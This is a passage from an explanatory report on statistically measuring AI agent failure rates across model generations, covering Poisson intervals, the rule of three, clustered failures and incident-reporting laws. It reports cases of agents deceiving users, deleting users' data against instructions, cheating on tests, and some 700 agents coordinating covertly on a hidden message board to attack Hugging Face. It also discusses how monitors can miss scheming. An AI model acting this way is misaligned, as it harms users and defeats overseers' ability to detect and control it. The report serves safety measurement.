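In the running example, A failed at 0.20% of its tasks and B failed at 0.50% of its own. A would have failed at about 1% of B's tasks, so after adjustment B's failure rate is half of A's. But if nobody would have given A those tasks, those failures would never have happened. Releasing B raised failures from 200 to 500 per 100,000 tasks, and knowing that A would have caused 1,000 doesn't help the people affected by the extra 300.

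If the failure rate is not adjusted for length and risk, developers can improve their record by avoiding hard work. A company that refused long tasks, or kept its best model out of hospitals, would look safer than one that took on such work and did it well. The unadjusted rate also leaves out the benefit to users. B carried out five times as many actions for its users, and employees would otherwise have done some of that work and made mistakes of their own.

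Adjusted rates also create a bad incentive, because a developer faces no penalty for encouraging customers to delegate more than they should, for example by advertising overnight runs or switching off approval requests by default. A developer that does this has caused part of the shift in the work, which gives a regulator good reason to hold it to the unadjusted rate.

Road safety researchers had a similar argument about seat belts. A belt makes a crash easier to survive, but a driver who feels safer may drive less carefully, which is known as *risk compensation*. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers had responded by taking more risks, which moved some of the danger from people in cars to pedestrians. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat-belt use across the United States did reduce deaths overall,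 though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made drivers less careful.

That result is only mildly reassuring for agents. People wear seat belts on trips they would have taken anyway, but many people adopt a better agent to give it more to do, so their behaviour could change much more. Bystanders can also be harmed, like Peltzman's pedestrians. When an unattended agent corrupts a hotel's bookings, the guests suffer for a risk that the developer chose to take.

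A developer could measure how much of the shift to longer work a new model causes by randomly assigning users to the old or new model, telling them which one they have, and letting them choose what to delegate. Randomly assigning tasks instead would show B failing half as often as A. Assigning users could show anything from that same result, if they would have moved to longer work without B, to B failing two and a half times as often as A, if B was the only reason they moved.

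## Rare failures and the amount of use needed to measure them

Two generations' failure rates can differ by chance, even when the generations do the same work and an analyst counts their failures the same way. Chance matters most when failures are few, and the worst failures are usually the rarest. In the running example, A had 2 harmful failures in 10,000 irreversible actions and B had 30 in 100,000, so B's rate looked 50% higher, but A's rate is based on only two events.

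### How far chance moves a small count

If failures happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a month follows the *Poisson distribution*. An agent that averages 2 harmful failures a month will have none in about one month out of seven, and four or more about as often, even if the agent doesn't change.

The analyst has the reverse problem. She has seen 2 failures and wants to know which averages could plausibly have produced them. The exact 95% confidence interval gives a range:

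- The lower limit is the average at which 2 or more failures would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is 0.24.
- The upper limit is the average at which 2 or fewer failures would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is 7.22.

McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* lists these limits for every count up to 30. For larger counts, a spreadsheet can calculate them from the chi-square distribution. For a count of *c*, they are

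lower limit = ½ χ²(0.025; 2*c*), upper limit = ½ χ²(0.975; 2*c* + 2),

where the first number in brackets is the percentile and the second is the degrees of freedom. Dividing the limits by the exposure turns them into rates:

| | Harmful failures | Interval for the count | Irreversible actions | Failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 10,000 | 2 (0.24 to 7.2) |
| B | 30 | 20.24 to 42.83 | 100,000 | 3 (2.0 to 4.3) |

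Every rate that fits B's record also fits A's, so these data do not show that B is worse. The intervals are slightly wider than necessary. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* shows that such intervals contain the true average more than 95% of the time.

Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real, so checking for overlap is only a rough test. A better method, described in *poisson.exact* in the R Documentation for the statistical language R, starts from the total number of harmful failures, which was 32 for A and B together. A took one in eleven of the irreversible actions. If the two were equally safe, each failure would have a one in eleven chance of being A's, and A would have 2 or fewer of the 32 about 43% of the time. By the same method, B's true rate could be anything from 0.38 to 13 times A's.

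More use of B would barely narrow that range. If B had 300 failures in a million irreversible actions, the range would still run from about 0.4 to 12 times A's rate, because A had only two failures. Waymo shows the same effect in comparing its 34 crashes in 71.1 million miles with a human benchmark. Once the benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, extra human driving barely changes the interval. For agents, the retired old model often limits the precision of the comparison.

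A small count can be enough to compare two failure rates if the gap between them is large. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.62 to 8.77, far below 58.

### When nothing has gone wrong

A count of zero also has an upper limit. The chance of *n* trials without a failure, (1 − *p*)ⁿ as in the compounding formula, falls to 5% when the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*, so a system that has never failed in *n* trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. (The two-sided interval in the last section would put the limit at 3.69/*n*. The rule of three puts all 5% of the error on one side, since a rate can't be below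 zero.)

The best-known use of this reasoning in road safety comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show, from road driving alone, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, because the one-sided limit for a single event is 4.74 instead of 3.

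That distance would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement. If the cars were only 5% better, it would need 215 billion.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two carmaking studies used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash counts. The objection is right in principle. For A's two harmful failures, the normal approximation gives an interval from −0.8 to 4.8, which includes impossible negative rates and stops well short of the exact upper limit of 7.2. But the objection hardly affects RAND's figures. The figure of 275 million miles does not depend on the approximation, and 11 billion miles would include about 99 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well.

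### OpenAI's count of zero

OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and that no real conversation had triggered the highest severity level (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). That level is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model deceives people in pursuit of its own plan.

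If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the rule of three puts the rate of such runs below about one in 7 million. But the rule assumes that the monitor, itself an OpenAI model, would have caught every one. If it catches only a share of them,

upper limit = 3 ÷ (runs × share caught).

With a monitor that catches one in ten, the limit rises to 1.5 per million. At that rate, OpenAI should expect 30 such runs among its 20 million, and all or nearly all of them would go unnoticed.

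OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. The monitor flagged everything that employees reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice, and a scheming model would try to avoid notice. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI noted that the test is easier than real use in several respects. The rule of three applies to the test too, so a monitor that catches 30 out of 30 planted cases could still miss up to about 10% of similar cases.

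Less than 0.1% of the traffic was unmonitored, mostly in custom or local setups. That gap matters little for measuring common misbehaviour, but 0.1% of 20 million runs is 20,000, and rare failures may well be concentrated in unusual setups.

The limit also applies only to the models used and the work done in those five months. OpenAI later disclosed problems with its internal use of an unreleased model. *openai shares some alignment problems*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's Dean Ball as saying that new risks can emerge as models become able to work for longer.

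### One attack or 700 failures

Both the Poisson interval and the rule of three assume that failures are independent, and sometimes they clearly are not. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a very hard hacking test, and each was supposed to work alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One agent had set up the board and passed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which assigned jobs to the others.

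Before the investigation, people believed that one or two agents had carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). When METR published its findings, an analyst counting agents would have had to multiply her count by at least 350, but the number of attacks would have stayed the same.

To see how this affects a rate, suppose that the test had 30,000 agents and that OpenAI ran 500 such tests in a year, with no other attack. Both numbers are invented.

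| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that joined an attack | 700 ÷ 30,000 agents | 2.3% | 2.2% to 2.5% |
| Attacks, per agent | 1 ÷ 30,000 agents | 0.003% | 0.0001% to 0.02% |
| Tests that led to an attack | 1 ÷ 500 tests | 0.2% | 0.005% to 1.1% |

The interval for agents is too narrow, despite looking the most precise, because it treats the failures of 700 agents as independent. Most of those agents were following a plan that others had made, and the count might have been zero if the first agent had never set up the board.

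The attacks-per-agent rate has a different fault. If OpenAI had put 60,000 agents into the same test and they had organised the same single attack, the rate would have halved, even though OpenAI's tests would have been just as likely to lead to an attack. Waymo avoids rates of injured people per mile for a related reason. As its fleet grows, more crashes will involve two of its own cars, so the rate would fall even if each car were involved in crashes just as often.

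The third calculation, which counts tests that led to an attack, is the best of the three for a developer who wants to know how often such attacks will happen, because separate tests come closest to being independent chances for one to occur. It is also the least precise, with an upper limit 220 times the lower one, because a single event gives little information about frequency.

The number of agents involved should still be recorded as part of the event's severity, because an attack by 700 agents is harder to stop than an attack by one. To estimate how readily agents follow one another into misconduct, a researcher would divide 700 by the 1,200 agents in contact and get 58%, although that figure comes from a single message board and might have been very different on another.

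To compare A and B, the analyst needs to set a rule for grouping failures before she looks at the counts. She might treat all failures with the same cause in one customer's system as one incident. Without such a rule, she could decide afterward to count 30 related failures as one incident or as 30, depending on which model she prefers.

### Intervals for failures that come in clusters

Suppose 20 of B's 30 harmful failures were the same wrong refund, issued repeatedly for one hotel chain, and the other 10 happened at 10 different customers. The simple interval of 20 to 43 would then be too narrow, because B's total depends heavily on whether that chain was among its customers.

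A common remedy is the *cluster bootstrap*. The analyst draws a new list of the same length at random from B's customers, so that some customers appear more than once and others not at all. All of a customer's failures and actions count each time it appears. She calculates the failure rate for the new list, repeats the draw and the calculation thousands of times, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the rates.

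Here the hotel chain would be missing from about 37% of the lists, leaving around 10 failures. It would appear once in another 37%, and in the rest it would appear at least twice, giving 50 failures or more. If B has many customers of similar size, the interval runs from about 5 to 75 failures, or roughly 0.5 to 7.5 per 10,000 irreversible actions, which is almost as wide as A's.

She can count incidents instead of failures. B had 11 incidents, with an exact interval of 5.5 to 19.7, or 0.55 to 2.0 per 10,000. If A's two failures were separate incidents, A's rate is 2 per 10,000 and B's is 1.1, so B looks better, but chance could easily explain the difference. She should count incidents when there are few clusters, because the bootstrap is unreliable then. If there were no failures, every list the bootstrap draws will contain zero failures and its interval will run from zero to zero.

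Clustering also weakens the bound given by the rule of three. If OpenAI's 20 million runs came from 2,000 projects, and scheming depended on something about the project, such as its instructions or the systems the agent could access, runs within a project would mostly have the same outcome. The 2,000 projects would then be the trials, and up to about 0.15% of projects could lead to scheming.

### New models arrive before the data do

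Suppose B's successor, C, fails half as often as B, and both get the same amount of use. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference, B would need to fail about 47 times and C about 24. These counts are the same for any kind of failure, so rarer failures take more use to reach them.

If B causes harm in 3 of every 10,000 irreversible actions and takes 100,000 such actions a month, it would reach 47 failures in about seven weeks. A much worse failure, such as the permanent loss of a company's records, might happen once per million irreversible actions. At the same level of use, reaching 47 of those would take 39 years.

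If the developer releases a new model every two months, B will have taken only 200,000 irreversible actions when C replaces it. At a true rate of one catastrophe per million actions, B has an 82% chance of causing none in that time. Even at ten times that rate, it would have a 14% chance of causing none. Two months without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that B is safe from the worst outcomes, and users will have switched to C before there is enough evidence to judge B.

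### Pooling generations

The developer can pool the records of several generations to estimate a failure rate for the company's agents in general, which is reasonable if the models fail at similar rates. But pooling hides the change between generations that she is looking for. Suppose four generations each have 5 harmful failures in 100,000 irreversible actions and the fifth has 15 in the same number. The pooled rate is 0.7 per 10,000, with an interval of about 0.5 to 1.0, and the fifth model's own rate of 1.5 is above that whole interval.

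An analyst could instead include the older models' record but give it less weight than the new model's. Suppose earlier generations had 12 failures in 60,000 irreversible actions and the new model has had none in 10,000. At a quarter of its weight, the old record counts as 3 failures in 15,000, so the combined estimate is 3 in 25,000, or 1.2 per 10,000. The choice of a quarter is a judgement about how similar the models are, and she can't check it until the new model has a long enough record of its own.

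Researchers have made a similar point against RAND's calculation, which treats a self-driving car as if nobody knew anything about it before it began to drive. A 2025 message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence that earlier precautions already justify. The same could be said of agents, which developers test before release. But the approach works only if the earlier confidence was justified, and a developer is not the best judge of that.

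### Counting precursors

Some events are much more common than disasters and often come before them. For agents, these include blocked attempts to delete data and searches for passwords the agent was not given. Kalra and Paddock's figures for self-driving cars show how much less use could be needed to measure the more common events. Showing that the cars match the human death rate takes 275 million failure-free miles, but only 3.9 million for the rate of reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. The same fleet of 100 cars could drive 1.6 million miles in a month.

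OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in the same period that it raised none at the highest severity. Chance alone would move a count of that size by only about 6% either way. But many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the agents, so a developer would have to remove those before comparing models.

Estimating disasters from precursors assumes that the two rise and fall in proportion, which sometimes isn't true. In Waymo's data, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury. At that ratio, Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes would imply about 10 serious ones, but it had about 3. Using injury crashes as the precursor would have shown that Waymo was safer, but would have overestimated its serious crashes about threefold.

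The error can also be in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra drew fewer severe flags than its predecessor in OpenAI's replays but attacked outsiders more often in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A developer who looked only at the flags would have expected fewer attacks.

Developers can reduce this risk by separately measuring how often a risky situation arises and how often the agent fails in it. Suppose the logs quickly show that an agent comes across a password it should not use in one task out of 2,000. Engineers then put the agent in that situation 300 times in a test environment, and it uses the password 3 times, or 1%. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one failure in 200,000 tasks. Observing three such failures in real use would take about 600,000 tasks. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the agent's behavior in the test matches its behavior in real use.

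### Weighting failures by severity

The analyst can also combine all failures into one score in which worse failures count for more, using severity grades like those from the replayed takeovers. This lets minor failures add information without counting as much as a lost database. But the weights are a value judgement, and they can decide the result. Suppose a minor failure scores 1 and each of A's 2 and B's 30 harmful failures scores either 10 or 100:

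| Weight of a harmful failure | A's score per 100,000 actions | B's score per 100,000 actions | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 29% lower |
| 100 | 19.9 | 34.7 | 74% higher |

Weighting does not remove the problem of small counts either. With a weight of 100, A's two harmful failures make up half its score, so one more or one fewer would change the score by a quarter. B had 500 failures, but its score is only as precise as a count of about 40. Heavier weights make a score more sensitive to chance because more of the score then comes from the rarest failures.

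## Judging a published rate without the developer's logs

A developer with complete logs can compare two models on similar work, test its failure detector and calculate how much chance could have affected the result. Most people who ask whether agents are getting safer, including journalists, customers and regulators, don't have those logs. They see the incidents that someone posts about or a company discloses, but they seldom see how many tasks ended without an incident.

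### Counting incidents on X

In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tried to track agents' misbehaviour from outside. They searched X for evidence of *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted behaviour that met only part of the definition, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

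One study collected 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, matched its search terms and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, Claude Code destroyed a live system that held two and a half years of students' work.

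| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Incidents per 1,000 of those posts | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.9-fold |

The last row is the normalized rise, 4.9 ÷ 1.7. The researchers report 2.94 because they average daily ratios. They also used a second baseline, posts that mention AI and express any negative reaction. Those grew 1.3-fold, so dividing by them gives a larger rise of about 3.9-fold.

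Chance is a poor explanation for the rise, because the 95% range for the 2.9-fold figure is about 2.2 to 3.7 if the incidents are treated as independent. A change of detector cannot explain it either, because the same model scored every month's posts.

### Why posts are a poor measure of use

Dividing incidents by posts gives the share of alarming posts that contain convincing evidence. This differs from the share of agents' tasks that go wrong, and it can rise even when agents behave no worse.

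People may simply have posted better evidence. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted, so a small improvement in the typical screenshot could have raised many more posts to that score. A coding agent shows the commands it runs, which are better evidence than a fragment of a chat. As people moved from chatbots to agents, more of their complaints may have qualified.

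Viral incidents, by contrast, make the normalized rise look smaller, because each one adds many posts to the denominator but only one incident to the numerator.

An outsider can still work out what would have to be true for the failure rate to have risen. Reported failures are exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported, so the change in the failure rate is 4.9 divided by the growth in agent use and by the growth in the share reported:

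| Growth in agent use | Growth in the share of failures reported | Implied change in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.9 times as high |
| 2-fold | None | 2.5 times as high |
| 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.4 times as high |
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | About the same |
| 5-fold | 1.7-fold | 42% lower |

The figure of 1.7 depends on a guess that people became more willing to report failures at the same pace as they posted more about scheming. Nobody has published the growth in agent use across all companies for those months. But the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone, so a threefold rise in agent use over the whole period is quite plausible. The study's results are therefore compatible with a failure rate that rose, fell or stayed the same.

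Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that their method cannot compare how prone different models are to scheming, or reliably track one model's tendency over time, because they don't know how many times a model could have schemed and did not. They suggest that the rise they found could come from wider deployment, heavier use or changed reporting habits. Several companies also released new models during the five months, so the trend cannot be attributed to any one of them.

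The study shows that some behaviours known from laboratory tests also occur in ordinary use. It also shows that news-based incident databases miss most of these cases, since the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of them.

The centre now runs the method as a continuing observatory, funded by the UK AI Security Institute. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the observatory's count as 306 incidents in July 2026. That is nearly double the 158 in June but slightly below the 319 in the month to 12 March. Weekly users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold between January and June. If the observatory still counted incidents as the study did, and people reported them as readily, incidents per use probably fell between March and July. Publicity about the attack on Hugging Face in July may also have prompted more people to post.

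According to Eastern Eye, the observatory thinks its figures are too low, because an incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it publicly. Most of the people who did so this year were software developers. Missing incidents distort a trend only if the share that goes missing changes, as it would if agents spread to office workers who are less likely to recognise a failure or to post a screenshot of it on X.

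### A catalogue with no denominator

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. It does not estimate how often this happens. The cases came from three places:

- METR took 18 from its own tests of models that companies had shared with it. Testers had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and METR kept those that looked most interesting after a quick review.
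- Another 24 came from public documents. Anthropic's reports on its models supplied 21 of these, and an OpenAI blog post supplied 3.
- Companies gave METR the last 2 anonymously.

This list is a poor basis for ranking models, because the counts depend on what Anthropic chose to describe for each model and how much testing it did. Of the 21 cases from Anthropic's reports, 13 involve Claude Mythos Preview, 7 involve Opus 4.7 and 1 involves Opus 4.6. Anthropic also has seven times as many cases as OpenAI, mostly because it published more detail, and a company that published nothing would have none.

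The catalogue is more useful for judging how serious the known cases are. METR had Claude Opus 4.7 grade each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and for deception (what it did to avoid detection). The agent did both in 25 cases, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. It never effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

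A company deciding whether to monitor its agents can use that finding without knowing the failure rate. A new kind of incident would also be informative. If a later edition included an agent that had erased its own logs, that single case would show that agents can do so, however many tasks other agents had completed.

An agent that successfully erased its traces would be among the least likely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

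### What developers cannot see

A developer could usually publish a failure rate for agents that run inside its own products, but it lacks some of the exposure and failure data for agents that customers build on its API.

Because Anthropic cannot link API requests into sessions, it has no count of its customers' tasks. It also cannot see the rest of a customer's system, so an agent that seems to act alone may have a person checking its work later.

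Suppose a travel company builds a refund agent on Claude. The agent proposes 1,000 refunds, 10 of them for the wrong amount, and an employee catches 8 of those before they are paid. The travel company counts 2 failures. Anthropic's records would show 1,000 similar actions and probably no failures, because the correct amounts can't be determined from those records. If the company then adopts a new model and stops checking refunds, all 10 wrong refunds could be paid, and Anthropic's records might look the same as before.

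Calculating a failure rate across many customers would require combining the customers' knowledge of what went wrong with the developer's count of what the agents did. Anthropic's February study recommends joint industry research on linking requests into sessions without compromising privacy. Such linking would correct the count of tasks, but it would not show Anthropic which tasks had failed, such as which refunds were wrong.

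### Questions for a published comparison

In September 2026 Lin and colleagues proposed that anyone who uses operational records to compare systems should first write an *evaluation contract*, which states what must be true for the records to support the claim. It covers five kinds of mismatch between the records and the claim, and each suggests a question to ask when someone claims that a new model fails less often. Their contract has no separate entry for chance, so the last row is an addition.

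| Possible mismatch | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Construct (the event counted is not the thing claimed) | Is the claim about the model or the whole product, and does the count include attempts that a person or safeguard stopped? |
| Exposure | What did the developer divide by, and did its typical size change between models? |
| Domain | Which users, products and kinds of work does the comparison cover, and did both models do that work? |
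| Capture | How did the developer find failures, and did it use the same method for both models? |
| Governance | Who chose the definitions and the baseline, and can anyone else check the data? |
| Chance | How many separate incidents are behind each rate? |

The governance row is the hardest to satisfy. Lin and colleagues point out that the organisation with the best access to the evidence often has the greatest interest in the result. They call for open methods, outside audits and controlled access to data, but do not want to exclude developers, because that would make many evaluations impossible.

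They also argue that developers should decide what to record before deployment, because the exposure may be impossible to recover afterwards. For example, a company that did not log in March which actions ran without approval cannot add that information in September.

Lin and colleagues developed the proposal for self-driving cars and did not test it on data. They say that further study is needed on how well it transfers to other fields. The proposal also gives no rule for a comparison that meets only four of its five criteria.

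### Trying the questions on a developer's claim

According to Anthropic's February study, between August and December 2025 Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People could easily cite this as evidence that newer models fail less.

Anthropic did not present the doubled success rate as a comparison of two models. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November, but the product and its users were changing too. A doubled success rate also doesn't mean that failures halved. Failures would fall by only 11% if success rose from 10% to 20%, but by two-thirds if it rose from 40% to 80%. Anthropic's post reports the doubling without the two rates, so readers can't calculate how much failures fell. Interventions are also not the same as failures.

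Interventions per session fell by 39%, but a session has no fixed size, so the figure would also fall if staff started opening a new session for each task.

The figures cover only Anthropic's employees, and the success rate covers only the hardest of four difficulty levels. Claude sorted the sessions into those levels. If a session looked harder because the agent struggled in it, the doubling of the success rate would understate the improvement.

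Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded. A reader would need to know whether the same version of Claude judged the August and December sessions, and how often it marked an unfinished task as successful because the final message sounded confident.

Anthropic chose the measures and holds the only copy of the data, so no outsider can repeat the analysis. The post doesn't give the number of sessions behind the two averages or an uncertainty interval for them. The claim is decent evidence that Anthropic's staff got more from Claude Code while stepping in less, but weak evidence that any particular model fails less often than its predecessor. It provides little evidence about other companies' agents.

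OpenAI's replay of past staff tasks on GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor does much better on these questions, because both models had the same tasks and the same monitor, and OpenAI published the counts. But the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of its predecessor's, and OpenAI ran and graded the test itself.

### What the law requires

Incident-reporting laws would be the obvious way to get both halves of a failure rate, but the main ones cover only the numerator.

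The EU AI Act sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the kind of incident. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to reporting the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the cause. They may have to add patterns from their monitoring, such as combined figures for near misses. These figures are the closest any of these rules comes to a denominator, but near misses are still events that went wrong. The Act does mention a model's number of registered users, but as a factor in deciding whether the model poses systemic risk.

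California's SB 53 (2025) generally gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline and requires similar details. Neither law requires developers to report how much people used the model.

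The California law also covers only the most serious events, such as deaths from a loss of control over a model, so the deletion of PocketOS's database would not normally qualify. From 2027 the state's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives, which will be another count without a denominator.

NHTSA's crash reporting order has the same gap because it doesn't require companies to report miles driven. California's new rules for self-driving cars require this, but the state's AI law has no equivalent requirement.

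### Disclosure that would be enough

An outsider does not need the logs themselves to check a comparison of two generations. A fairly short table would do, if the developer drew a random sample of, say, 100,000 tasks from each model over the same weeks and published:

- the number of tasks in each group of length and risk, sorted by features fixed before the agent started
- the number of actions, and the share that ran without approval
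- failures in each group by severity, with attempts and completed acts listed separately, and the number of distinct incidents
- how the developer found the failures, and what share of planted failures its detector caught
- the dates of any changes to default settings or safeguards

With this information, a reader could recalculate every comparison of A and B in the running example, and a customer could apply her own mix of work.

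Developers will object that publishing usage figures reveals their market share. Publishing only a failure rate with its confidence interval doesn't fully protect them, because the interval's width reveals roughly how many tasks the rate is based on. From a rate of 5 failures per 1,000 tasks with an interval of 4.6 to 5.5, a competitor can work out that there were about 500 failures, and so about 100,000 tasks. Calculating the rate from a sample of fixed size avoids this, since the interval then reveals only the size of the sample.

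A sample is too small for the rarest failures, so the developer has to search all its traffic for them. It can still keep each model's total traffic private by publishing exposure as an index, with the old model's set to 100. In the running example, the index would be 100 for both models' tasks, 100 for A's actions and 500 for B's. With 200 failures for A and 500 for B, readers could work out that B fails 2.5 times as often per task and half as often per action. Developers already report growth this way, as OpenAI did with Codex's weekly users. A regulator who wants to know the total harm would still need the real numbers, which the developer could supply in confidence.

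Developers can't publish transcripts of agents' sessions, because the sessions contain customers' code, emails and medical records. Aggregate figures are much less sensitive. Anthropic's June study of Claude Code covered sessions from about 235,000 people and used methods designed to protect their privacy.

Under those protections, Anthropic's February study left out any group of actions that came from too few customers, so an unusual and dangerous use by two or three companies would never appear. An outside auditor bound to secrecy could examine the groups too small to publish.

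Keeping records for longer also creates a risk that someone will steal or misuse them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and the companies deploying agents retain information such as activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, which investigators could request after an incident. These records would help explain why one agent failed, but estimating a failure rate also requires a random sample of sessions in which nothing went wrong. The customers in those sessions have reported no problem and may see no reason for anyone to keep their data.

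A developer that searches its records thoroughly will find and publish more failures than one that barely looks, so the detector's catch rate belongs in the table. Suppose one company reports 40 failures in 100,000 tasks with a detector that catches 80% of planted failures, and another reports 25 in 100,000 with a detector that catches 40%. Dividing by the catch rates gives about 50 failures for the first company and 63 for the second, so the first company probably has the safer agent even though it reported more failures.
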